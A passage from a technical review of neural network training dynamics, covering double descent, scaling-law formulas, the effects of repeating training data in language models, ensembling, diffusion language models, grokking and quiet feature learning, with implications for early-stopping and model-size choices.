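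The law predicts the lowest validation loss in a run, so it assumes that the developer keeps the best checkpoint. Bryant and Liu saw no double-descent peak in their experiments and give two likely reasons: using the lowest loss suppresses the peak, and a narrow peak could fall between the widely spaced sizes they tested.

If using the best checkpoint removed the peak, a developer who does the same will avoid it too. If the peak fell between the tested sizes, a full-scale model could still have a size at the peak. Researchers could find out which of these explanations is right by testing closely spaced sizes around the point where training loss approaches zero, and comparing the best checkpoints with the final ones.

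The form of the law also rules out a second descent. As *N* grows with the dataset fixed, the overfitting term grows without bound and the loss approaches *L*₀. Bryant and Liu required this limit before fitting any data. It conflicts with the over-parameterised regime that Nakkiran and colleagues describe, in which performance keeps improving as models grow. A developer who fits the law to a rising stretch of losses will therefore always predict that even larger models do worse, whether or not the error would fall again.

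This matters most when data are expensive. In an illustrative calculation with a fixed budget, Bryant and Liu raised the price of data relative to compute 1,000-fold, from the level of web text to that of expert labels. The best model shrank from 4.4 billion to 210 million parameters, and the recommended number of epochs rose from about 3 to 1,250. A model trained for 1,250 epochs could come much closer to fitting its data than a language model trained for one, so a double descent peak over model size is more likely to matter.

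### Power laws that bend

Some formulas can represent a second descent. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends. With two bends, their formula is

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*₁)^(1/*f*₁))^(−*c*₁*f*₁) × (1 + (*x*/*d*₂)^(1/*f*₂))^(−*c*₂*f*₂)

Here *y* is the loss or another measure of performance, *x* is the quantity that grows, such as model size, and *a* is the limit that *y* approaches. On logarithmic axes, a plot of *y* − *a* against *x* consists of nearly straight segments. Each *d* sets the position of a bend, each *f* sets how gradual it is, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ set how much the slope changes. A peak requires two bends. For example, with *c*₀ = 0.3, *c*₁ = −0.5 and *c*₂ = 0.6, the slope goes from −0.3 to +0.2 and then to −0.4.

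Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to Nakkiran and colleagues' translation results. The formula reproduced the double descent and predicted the loss of larger models. But the fit over model size used points around both bends, so it extrapolated from a peak that was already visible in the data.

They also examined how early a bend becomes predictable. When a small transformer learned to add four-digit numbers, its performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from training sets as large as 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no random variation, they needed results up to 415. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp bend that lies far enough beyond the largest run.

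The formula shows why. In the example above with *a* = 0, a sharp second bend (*f*₂ = 0.1) changes the loss by less than 0.01% at half the size where the bend occurs, which ordinary variation between training runs would hide. A gradual bend (*f*₂ = 0.5) changes the loss by about 6% at that point. A developer might detect that, but would have to distinguish it from the effect of small changes in the other constants.

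Flexibility also has drawbacks. Bryant and Liu tested a version with two bends on the Chinchilla runs, and its typical error was about 6.7% when the runs with the most compute were held out. The comparison puts this version at a disadvantage because they followed the usual practice of combining model size, data and compute into a single measure of scale, so the formula could not distinguish a shortage of parameters from a shortage of data.

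Most methods of fitting scaling laws produce one best curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to produce a range of possible curves, and its tests include the double-descent results of Nakkiran and colleagues. A range is more useful than a single curve when the loss might change direction. But if the available runs show no trace of a second bend, the estimated probability of one depends almost entirely on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

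### A peak between two power laws

A theory of the data can supply some of the information missing from the curve. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) studies a regression model in which most features are rare but informative when they appear, like an unusual medical term in a set of documents. In the paper's main case, the *j*-th feature appears in 1/*j*² of the examples, so the tenth appears in one out of 100. A model cannot learn the effect of a feature that never appears in its training data.

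With *D* examples, about 1.77√*D* features appear at least once. When the number of parameters, *N*, is far below this, model size is the main limit, and the loss falls in proportion to *N*^(−2.3). When *N* is far above it, data is the main limit, and the loss falls in proportion to *D*^(−1.15). The loss peaks sharply between these two regimes, where *N* matches the number of features seen.

This places the peak at a much smaller model size than comparing parameters with examples would suggest. With 10,000 examples, the peak is at about 177 parameters, or 56 examples per parameter. A model with 20 examples per parameter would already be past it. If real data are sparse in this way, a high ratio of data to parameters does not by itself keep a model trained to completion away from the threshold.

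Sous and Winer also calculated the best way to divide compute between model size and data by minimising the sum of the two power laws, a smooth formula that leaves out the peak. The best model size grows with √*D*, as does the size at the peak, so enlarging model and data in the recommended proportion never moves the model away from the threshold. In their simulations, the losses came close to the predicted optimum just to the side of the peak with more data. A developer who planned with the smooth formula could end up on the peak by using slightly too little data.

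They note that regularisation or early stopping smooths out the peak. Their theory covers a linear model trained to completion without label noise, and their non-linear experiments used a network with a frozen first layer. They have not tested the theory on deep networks or transformers, and they suggest that training for only a few passes may hide some of the effects of sparsity.

### Forecasting a peak from one side

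None of these formulas can reliably forecast a distant peak using only runs with models too small to reach it. The loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula never rises with size, Bryant and Liu's law allows a rise but no later fall, and a broken power law needs runs close to each bend. The sparse-feature theory can forecast a distant peak, but only from a smaller experiment that crossed its own peak. The theory's loss curves for different amounts of data have the same shape after rescaling, so a peak at 177 parameters with 10,000 examples implies one at about 1,770 parameters with a million examples.

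A developer who has seen only rising test error could also tell from the training loss that a threshold is near. In the regression example at the start of this section, the squared error on the training examples is about 4.4 with 20 features, 2.4 with 50 and 0.8 with 80. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero at 95 features, close to the true threshold of 100. The training error does not show how high the peak is or whether larger models will do better than the smallest ones.

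To answer that, the developer needs a result from beyond the peak, which can take little compute to get by training on less data. With 25 examples instead of 100, the peak in the regression example moves to 25 features. The full 200-feature model then has an excess risk of 4.5, which is still lower than the 5.0 of a model with no features, so the small experiment correctly favours the large model. In a neural network, the result might change with the amount of data. Repeating the test with subsets of different sizes would show whether the larger model's advantage grows or shrinks as the data increases.

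## What happens when language models reuse their training data

One-pass training keeps language models away from the interpolation threshold, but it needs a steady supply of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used to train language models grows fourfold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute requires twice the text. A developer who already trains on all the suitable text available would therefore have to nearly double the number of epochs each year to keep following the rule.

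At first, repeating training data helps a model about as much as adding new data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and measured how much new text would have lowered the loss as much as the repeated text did. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four to five epochs.

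With many more epochs, a model can memorise its text and approach the interpolation threshold. The unpredictable part of the text then acts much like label noise, so the conditions for double descent seem to be met.

### Repeating a small part of the data

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), an early study of partial repetition, contains the clearest example of double descent in language models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small subset that the model saw many times. An intermediate number of repeats harmed performance most. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform almost as badly as one with 340 million.

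They explain this with rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0, one with 400 million about 2.2, and memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising the repeated tenth takes up half of the larger model's capacity, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though predictions on the rest of the text get worse. A large subset repeated a few times is too big to memorise, and a tiny one takes up little capacity. The damage peaked between these extremes, where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

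When 90% of the training tokens came from a repeated subset, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training if the model saw that subset between 100 and 10,000 times. When the share was 50%, the peak became a long plateau. These runs don't show what happens on a fixed dataset, because 10% to 50% of the tokens were new and may have caused part of the later fall.

Repetition also distorted comparisons of model size. With 122 repeats, loss followed the usual power law up to about 100 million parameters and then departed from it, so trials on smaller models would not have revealed the damage. With 1,220 repeats, a model with 100 million parameters performed like one with 55 million, and a model with a billion performed like one with 800 million. The tenfold increase in parameters therefore had the effect of a nearly fifteenfold one, and a developer who extrapolated from those two models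 would overestimate the gain from the next increase in size.

Test loss also understated the harm to particular abilities. With 3% of the tokens repeated, test loss rose by at most as much as it would if the model were about 15% smaller. But on a test of copying a paragraph that appeared several times in the input, the same models performed like models with as few as a third of the parameters. Hernandez and colleagues found matching damage to induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue a pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

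Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths scaled to model size. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents. Final loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. Because loss falls slowly with compute, even these small increases are equivalent to losing a large share of the compute. In the worst case, the largest model did only as well as a run without repeats would have done with 67% of the compute.

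The most damaging number of repeats depended on the number of parameters, *N*:

*R* ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰/*N*^0.96

This comes to about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 150 for the largest. For a model with 34 billion parameters, the formula gives fewer than two. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it for exact predictions at very large sizes, where it eventually gives less than one repeat. Even so, an amount of repetition that does little harm in a small trial could be close to the worst amount for the full-sized model.

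A similar peak appears in linear regression when examples are duplicated, the answers contain no noise and some features are hidden from the model. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

### Repeating the whole corpus

When developers repeat all of their text, validation loss usually follows a plain U-shaped curve. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 to 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Validation loss reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as model size increased from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

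Their fits also show that increasing model size helps little when text is scarce. With each model at its best epoch, ten times as many parameters reduced the gap between the loss and its estimated floor by about 5%, while ten times as much text reduced it by about 32%.

Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same billion tokens of web text for up to 32 epochs, and the three smallest sizes for 64 as well. They trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate to suit the length of each run. For the five largest sizes, they summarised the best number of epochs as

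*R*\* ≈ 4.5 × (*U*/*N*)^0.51

where *U* is the number of unique tokens. A model with 250 million parameters has four unique tokens per parameter, so the formula gives 4.5 × 4^0.51, or about nine epochs. The table compares the formula with their measurements.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Best epochs, measured | Best epochs, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 71 | No clear rise by 64 | 40 |
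| 31 million | 32 | No clear rise by 64 | 26 |
| 59 million | 17 | No clear rise by 64 | 19 |
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

In the five largest models, loss rose after reaching its minimum, and Chai and Xiong report no second fall. The two largest did worse after 32 epochs than after one. The formula predicts that the three smallest models would start to overfit well before epoch 64, but they didn't clearly do so. A developer who tried only those sizes could conclude that repetition is harmless and train the full-sized model for far too long.

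The formula's constant also seems to depend on how the models are built and trained. In a second set of runs, Chai and Xiong used a different family of models and gave each one 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The formula predicts about seven epochs at that ratio, but on web text the minimum came after 3.7 to 4.4 epochs. This number hardly changed as the models grew from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, so a small trial is a much better guide to the number of epochs if the developer shrinks the text in proportion to the model.

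The gap between training and validation loss can also mislead. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text many times in a row before moving on to the next, loss on unseen text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats evenly, yet the gap almost disappeared. Someone who took a small gap as a sign of good generalisation would have preferred the worse run.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, tested whether a constant learning rate was causing the late rise in loss. They trained models with 336 million parameters on ten small collections of text, code and other records, the largest with 7.4 million tokens. Without any special treatment of the data, every model reached its minimum loss within eight epochs. On Korean and Japanese web text, lowering the learning rate during training reduced the later rise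 by only 7% to 12%.

They also used an artificial source of text whose entropy they could calculate. Its entropy is the lowest average loss that any predictor can achieve on new text from it. Over about 66 epochs, training loss fell far below this limit, which is possible only through memorisation, and validation loss rose. When the same model had abundant data, validation loss rose by at most 0.004 after its minimum. This is strong evidence that repetition causes the rise. The run with repeated data also shows that a language model can memorise a great deal of noise and still end a long run with validation loss far above its minimum.

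On these curves, a patience rule that stops training after five checks without improvement (about 3.3 epochs on the largest collections) chose the lowest point of the whole run in 172 of 174 cases.

### Why late error grows, and why averaging helps

Yang and colleagues use random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, to explain the late rise. Each model has *N* adjustable parameters and trains on the same *P* examples in every epoch. Training time, τ, is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. When *N* = *P* and the answers contain no noise, part of the expected test error eventually grows as √τ, so training four times as long doubles that part.

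The earlier account of regression gives an intuition for the square root. At the threshold, some directions in the data have very small singular values σ, and the number of directions with σ² below a small value *x* is proportional to √*x*. By time τ, gradient descent has fitted roughly the directions with σ² above 1/τ. Each one adds an error proportional to 1/σ², so the sum of these errors grows as √τ. This happens even with correct labels, because the part of the signal that the model can't represent acts as noise.

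Across possible datasets, there are always smaller singular values left to fit, so the expected error in this model never falls again. When *N* and *P* differ, the smallest values stay away from zero and the error stops growing. The theory therefore explains why the error can rise and stay high, but not why it would descend a second time.

Now suppose that *E* models with different random features train on the same examples, and that their predictions are averaged. The expected error is

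*L*(τ) = *C*(τ) + (*S*(τ) − *C*(τ))/*E*

*S* is the expected squared error of a single model. *C* is the average product of two models' errors on the same input, which measures the error the models share. Only *S* keeps growing, so averaging four models cuts the growing part of the error to a quarter.

The best stopping time follows from this formula. In one of the cases that Yang and colleagues analyse, the shared error approaches its limit as *J*/√τ, while a single model's error grows as *H*√τ, where *J* and *H* are constants. For a large ensemble, the part of the error that depends on training time is then about

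*J*/√τ + *H*√τ/*E*

This is lowest at τ = *JE*/*H*, so doubling the number of models doubles the best training time. For other kinds of target, the best time grows as *E*^(2/3) or approaches a fixed value.

Yang and colleagues averaged the scores that several language models gave to each possible next token. On 100 million tokens, averaging four models with 85 million parameters each gave a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, which has about as many parameters as the four combined and takes as much compute to train. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a difference of 0.16 nats corresponds to giving the correct token about 17% more probability. Across six model sizes, the advantage of averaging over a wider or deeper model was 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

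Averaging also delayed the minimum. The best number of epochs grew as *E*^0.27, where *E* is the number of models averaged, so four models should train for about 45% longer than one. This growth is slower than in the theory's two cases where the best training time keeps increasing, and Yang and colleagues claim only a qualitative match.

They also tested the explanation more directly by estimating, on 20 million tokens, how much averaging could reduce a model's loss. The possible reduction was nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates (about 6.6 epochs) but had grown about tenfold by epoch 40. Much of the late error is therefore variance between models. This agrees with Cheng and Spiegel's experiments on image networks, where averaging removed most of the peak.

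Yang and colleagues used no weight decay in these runs, and a stronger penalty on large weights can change the result of a size comparison. Kim and colleagues limited their models to 200 million tokens of text. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. When they tuned weight decay as well, the largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and loss fell steadily with size:

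*L* = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

with *N* in billions of parameters. The first comparison had made the larger model look like a mistake when the fault lay in the regularisation. The regression formulas in the previous section gave the same result, since the best penalty removed the peak there too.

Averaging several models lowered the loss further. As more models with 300 million parameters were added to the ensemble, its loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34. Three models were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated loss of a single, infinitely large model. The limit fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than would be best for it alone. A developer who plans to average several models should therefore use the ensemble's loss to decide when to stop, since stopping each model at its own minimum may be too early.

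Using several models together takes more compute to run than using one. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by training a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model is trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and generates text by filling in a blank passage over several steps. A passage of *L* tokens gives an autoregressive model only *L* prediction tasks, but there are 2^*L* ways to choose which tokens to hide. Repeated text therefore gives a diffusion model new prediction tasks in every epoch, much as fresh noise does for an image diffusion model.

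Diffusion language models provide the best evidence that double descent can occur when a language model repeats its whole corpus. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained about 24,000 models with different sizes, amounts of text and numbers of epochs. Validation loss usually fell and then rose, but a small share of the long runs showed double descent. To fit their scaling law, they assumed a single descent and cut off the second peak in those runs. The law therefore can't predict when a second descent will occur, and the paper doesn't report whether the loss fell below its first minimum during the second descent.

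In the diffusion fit, the best number of epochs is proportional to *U*^0.39/*N*^0.55, which gives about 260 epochs for a billion parameters and a billion tokens. Chai and Xiong measured a minimum at about four epochs for an autoregressive model of that size on the same amount of text. The two studies used different data and settings, and the diffusion fit tends to overestimate the best number of epochs, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

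*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares autoregressive and diffusion models with a billion parameters, each trained on 96 billion tokens, including repeats. Autoregressive models did better when most of the text was new. Diffusion models overtook them when text was scarce, and a diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive one with 1.5 billion. Large diffusion models trained on little text also overfitted eventually, in runs of up to 1,000 epochs. The paper estimates that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach its best performance.

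*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives a similar result for 100 million unique tokens. After hundreds of epochs, diffusion models reached a validation loss of 3.55, compared with 3.71 for the best autoregressive models. The true gap may be larger, because diffusion loss is an upper bound on negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive loss measures exactly.

A much smaller experiment had the opposite result. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained autoregressive and diffusion models for 50 epochs on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The best autoregressive model had a loss of 6.58 bits per token, against 7.08 for the best diffusion model. The short runs may explain the difference, since diffusion models gain most from long training.

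Fraij and Dauncey also looked for a peak in test loss as they widened the models. One appeared after about 21 epochs of training for autoregressive models and 33 for diffusion models, but it disappeared when they stopped each model at its best epoch. Without early stopping, loss stayed high in the widest models of both kinds, with no pronounced second descent. They suggest that the strong second descent seen in image classification may not carry over to language, though they tested only one very small dataset.

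Researchers disagree about why diffusion models get more from repeated text than autoregressive models do. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), an autoregressive model did almost exactly as well as a full diffusion model when its input tokens were hidden as in diffusion training. In the direct comparison by Ni and colleagues, hiding a fixed share of the input tokens helped autoregressive models but left them well behind diffusion models. The two teams hid tokens in different ways, which may account for the disagreement.

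Other ways of varying the input also reduce overfitting. Shin and Kim replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, which removed more than a third of the late rise in loss on Korean and Japanese web text but lowered the minimum loss by less than 0.1 nats. Comparing final losses therefore makes such a method look much more useful than comparing best checkpoints does.

### When validation loss and task accuracy part ways

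A model can keep getting better at a task after its validation loss has started to rise. Ni and colleagues observed this in an autoregressive model with a billion parameters, which they trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens. Its validation loss began to rise during the run, but its answers to multiple-choice questions kept improving.

This happens because the model's answer on such tests is the option to which it gives the lowest loss, so only the order of the losses matters. If the correct option has a loss of 2.4 and a wrong one 2.3, the model answers wrongly. If further training raises these losses to 2.8 and 3.1 respectively, the model answers correctly, even though it predicts both options less well. Ni and colleagues found that, on average, the losses on correct and incorrect options both rose and the gap between them widened.

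In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, the autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise at around 10,000 training steps, but its accuracy on two tests did not decline until about 30,000. Stopping when validation loss began to rise would have ended useful training at about a third of its length. This is stronger evidence against that stopping rule than the small image run of Erkek and colleagues, where accuracy only held steady as validation loss rose.

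The delay doesn't last indefinitely, and it may be shorter for some tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued training an existing language model for up to 180 epochs on 100 million tokens of mathematics. Accuracy peaked at around 50 epochs and then fell sharply as validation loss rose. Loss on the more predictable half of the tokens stayed close to zero, while loss on the least predictable quarter fell and then rose. In a worked solution, those unpredictable tokens often occur at the decisive steps, where a mistake can make the whole answer wrong. Multiple-choice tests are less sensitive to such mistakes because the model only has to rank the options.

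Validation loss is still useful for comparing training methods. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every method that varied the repeated text gave a 150-million-parameter model higher average accuracy than the baseline. However, the methods' ranking by loss only roughly matched their ranking by accuracy, and a 0.05 difference in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of accuracy. A developer who cares about a particular task should keep some checkpoints from after the loss minimum and test them on that task, with enough questions to detect differences of that size.

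### How far the experiments reach

Two sets of experiments make an early second descent unlikely for autoregressive models that repeat all of their training text. Yang and colleagues trained models of up to 680 million parameters for 40 epochs, and Chai and Xiong trained models of 127 million to 2 billion parameters for up to 32 epochs. Neither team reports a second fall in validation loss. The runs lasted about two to nine times as long as the models took to reach their minimum validation loss.

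A second descent is still possible much later in training. In Kubo and colleagues' largest image classifier, test loss began to fall again after about 70 times as much training as it took to begin rising. At the same ratio, Chai and Xiong's 2-billion-parameter model would need about 250 epochs to reach a second descent. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in language models, but 32 epochs is a short run by the standards of the image experiments.

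The evidence on model size is also limited. Ni and colleagues trained autoregressive models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for 96 epochs on a billion unique tokens, and the larger ones did worse. They used the same training settings at every size, so the result doesn't show how the larger models would have done with the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues found necessary. The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these, and the experiments on partial repetition suggest that the most harmful number of repeats changes with size.

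Even if a second descent occurs after hundreds of epochs, it may not be worth the compute. In the 2-billion-parameter example, a run of 250 epochs would use as much compute as training almost 70 models to their minimum loss at 3.6 epochs. To justify that compute, the second minimum would have to be lower than the loss of an ensemble of those models.

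## What can change while the loss stays flat

In double descent, error on unseen data rises visibly before the late improvement. Deciding when to stop is harder when performance on unseen data stays flat for a long time and then improves abruptly, because until then the run can look exactly like one that has finished learning.

### Grokking

Grokking is a late jump to good test performance, long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered it in transformers with about 400,000 parameters that learned to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One task was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about its size or digits.

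Power and colleagues trained on half of the full table's 9,312 equations and used the rest for validation. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 updates, but validation accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to become almost perfect. At their usual batch size of 512 equations, 100,000 updates is about 11,000 epochs.

Validation loss in this run rose from about update 100 to update 100,000 and then fell again, so it went through a double descent while accuracy hardly moved. An early-stopping rule with ordinary patience would have stopped the run far too soon, whether it monitored loss or accuracy, and would have restored a network that got almost every new equation wrong.

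Waiting isn't a safe policy either. On one of the more complicated operations, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks memorised their training examples but never generalised within the time allowed, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

The delay also depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained on a task that combined rearrangements of five objects. When the training set covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose almost together, so a developer who suspects grokking may gain more by adding data than by training longer.

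### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Power and colleagues compared several training methods on the rearrangement task, running each for 100,000 updates. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other methods. But it isn't essential, as they used none in the division run, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

Linear regression shows how weight decay can improve a model that already fits its data. With more features than examples, weights in directions the examples don't span have no effect on training error, so gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. If those values are large, the weights cause errors on new examples, and only weight decay shrinks them.

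Suppose there is no noise and the correct weights in the unspanned directions are zero. Each update closes 10% of the remaining distance in the spanned directions, while weight decay shrinks the other weights by 0.01%. After 100 updates, the model fits its training data almost exactly, but the other weights are still at 99% of their starting size. They need about 23,000 updates to shrink to 10%, which cuts the squared error they cause to 1% of its starting value. At update 100, test error is falling by only about 0.02% per update, so a patience rule that ignores very small improvements could stop training there.

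Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that grokking occurs in this kind of regression and derived bounds on the delay. They could lengthen or eliminate the delay by changing the training settings, and they conclude that grokking results from specific training conditions rather than from an inherent failure of deep learning.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gives a similar account of neural networks. Training loss typically forms an L when plotted against the overall size of the weights, while test loss forms a U. A network with large weights can therefore be on the flat part of the L, with almost no training loss, while its test loss is still high on the side of the U. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights, which moves the network towards the bottom of the U.

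Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules. But their example with handwritten digits required unusual settings. According to Chou and colleagues, it multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Test accuracy ended at around 80%, although a support vector machine, a much older method, can reach nearly 98% on the same task. The delay disappeared with standard settings. In practice, changing the initial weights would be a better response to this kind of plateau than waiting.

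Grokking without weight decay needs another explanation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that separates one useful feature from many irrelevant ones. Near the interpolation threshold, the weight on the useful feature can be almost right while leftover weights on the irrelevant features delay or prevent high test accuracy.

### One phenomenon or two

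Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that both effects occur because networks learn some of the patterns that generalise well more slowly than they memorise. They distinguish three kinds of pattern:

- heuristics, which a network learns quickly and which generalise well;
- overfitting patterns, which it learns a little later and which generalise poorly;
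- slow patterns, which generalise well and which training eventually favours.

In their model, the share of training examples that pattern *i* classifies correctly at time *t* is

*pᵢ*(*t*) = γᵢ/(1 + e^(−αᵢ(*t* − *bᵢ*)))

Here γᵢ is the largest share the pattern reaches, *bᵢ* is the time at which it reaches half that share, and αᵢ sets how abruptly it develops. Each pattern also has a score for how well it generalises. If several patterns classify an example correctly, test accuracy depends on their average score, unless the slow pattern is among them, in which case only its score counts.

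The table applies these rules to two invented cases. The heuristic and the slow pattern always generalise, and the overfitting pattern never does. In the first case, the heuristic covers 80% of examples and the slow pattern covers 90%. In the second, the heuristic covers 2% and the slow pattern covers 100%.

| Patterns learned so far | Case 1: training accuracy | Case 1: test accuracy | Case 2: training accuracy | Case 2: test accuracy |
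|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 80% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Heuristic and overfitting | 100% | 40% | 100% | 1% |
| All three | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The first case is double descent and the second is grokking. They differ only in how many examples the heuristic and the slow pattern cover. Test accuracy falls by half in both when the network overfits, but a fall from 2% to 1% is too small to see on an ordinary plot.

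Davies and colleagues found a small bump of this kind in the division task. Zero divided by anything is zero, and these equations make up about 1% of the table. The network learned this rule early, and test accuracy briefly rose above chance. Accuracy on the rest of the table then fell below chance, probably because each answer occurs only once for a given divisor, so an answer memorised for that divisor is always wrong for its unseen equations.

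They also predicted that grokking should appear as models grow, not just as training continues. To check, they trained transformers of different widths on the division task for 400,000 updates. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the point where the models could fit the training data, and fell again. Test accuracy improved only at greater widths than training accuracy did. A developer who compared the smaller models by test accuracy would have seen little reason to try a larger one.

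The width experiment is better evidence than the three-pattern model, because the model has enough adjustable parameters to produce either curve. The model's order of stages, with overfitting in the middle, is also assumed rather than explained.

One reason to distinguish double descent from grokking is that weight decay affects them differently. Pezeshki and colleagues found that it can stop a network from learning slow features in double descent. In grokking, weight decay speeds up generalisation, and Davies and colleagues suggest that it mainly hinders memorisation, which makes the general pattern easier to learn.

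Grokking and double descent also differ in what changes inside the network. Chou and colleagues measured how easily a network's features could be separated by class. In grokking, 5% to 50% of the total improvement in separability on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. In their double-descent example, the features became harder to separate while test accuracy fell. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also argues that the two are different kinds of transition, because in a linear model double descent follows a different mathematical law near its critical point.

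For stopping rules, the most important difference between grokking and double descent is that grokking can occur without test error first falling and then rising. If a task has no useful heuristic, test accuracy can start at chance and stay there until the model learns the slower pattern.

### Quiet features

Loss can also stay flat in one-pass training, where no example is repeated and so memorisation can't explain the delay. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including adding and multiplying binary numbers, visiting the points of a network in a set order (breadth-first search), and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Their 18,544 one-pass runs used compute budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ operations, or up to 10¹⁶ for multiplication.

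In six of the tasks, the lowest validation loss at each budget improved little or not at all over a wide range of budgets, then dropped steeply. For addition and three other tasks, it stayed roughly constant before falling almost to zero. The loss also dropped in a similar way within single runs, so a flat stretch could mislead someone deciding when to stop training as well as someone choosing a model size.

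Binary addition shows why partial progress may not reduce the loss. Each digit of the sum depends on three bits: one from each number and the carry from the previous position. The digit is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A network that computes the carry and reads the bit from one number, but does not yet use the bit from the other, still has only a 50% chance of getting the digit right. Its loss stays at ln 2 (about 0.69) until it combines all three bits.

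Naidu and colleagues looked for these intermediate steps with linear probes, simple models trained to predict a value such as the carry from the network's internal activity. They call a feature quiet if a probe can detect it before the task loss starts to fall. The carry was quiet in addition and multiplication, and so was the queue of points still to explore in breadth-first search.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so they also tested whether the features were necessary. They removed the part of the internal activity that the probe relied on, and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction. For addition, the extra change in test accuracy, in percentage points, was:

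| Bits in each number | Carry removed | Next bit of the first number removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32 | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64 | −75.1 | −6.4 |

Removing the queue in breadth-first search lowered performance by 43.6 points, and removing the carry in multiplication lowered it by 20.3. The results for the carry are consistent, but those for the next bit of the first number vary so much that the network may sometimes get that bit another way.

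These tests show that trained networks rely on most of the quiet features, but not that a network with a quiet feature will go on to solve the task, which a developer would need to know before paying for more training. Researchers would have to probe many runs, including ones that never succeed, to check whether the feature predicts the outcome. They would also need to know the right algorithm in advance to design the probes. For many quiet features, the probe's error rose again after the task loss fell, possibly because the network had switched to another representation.

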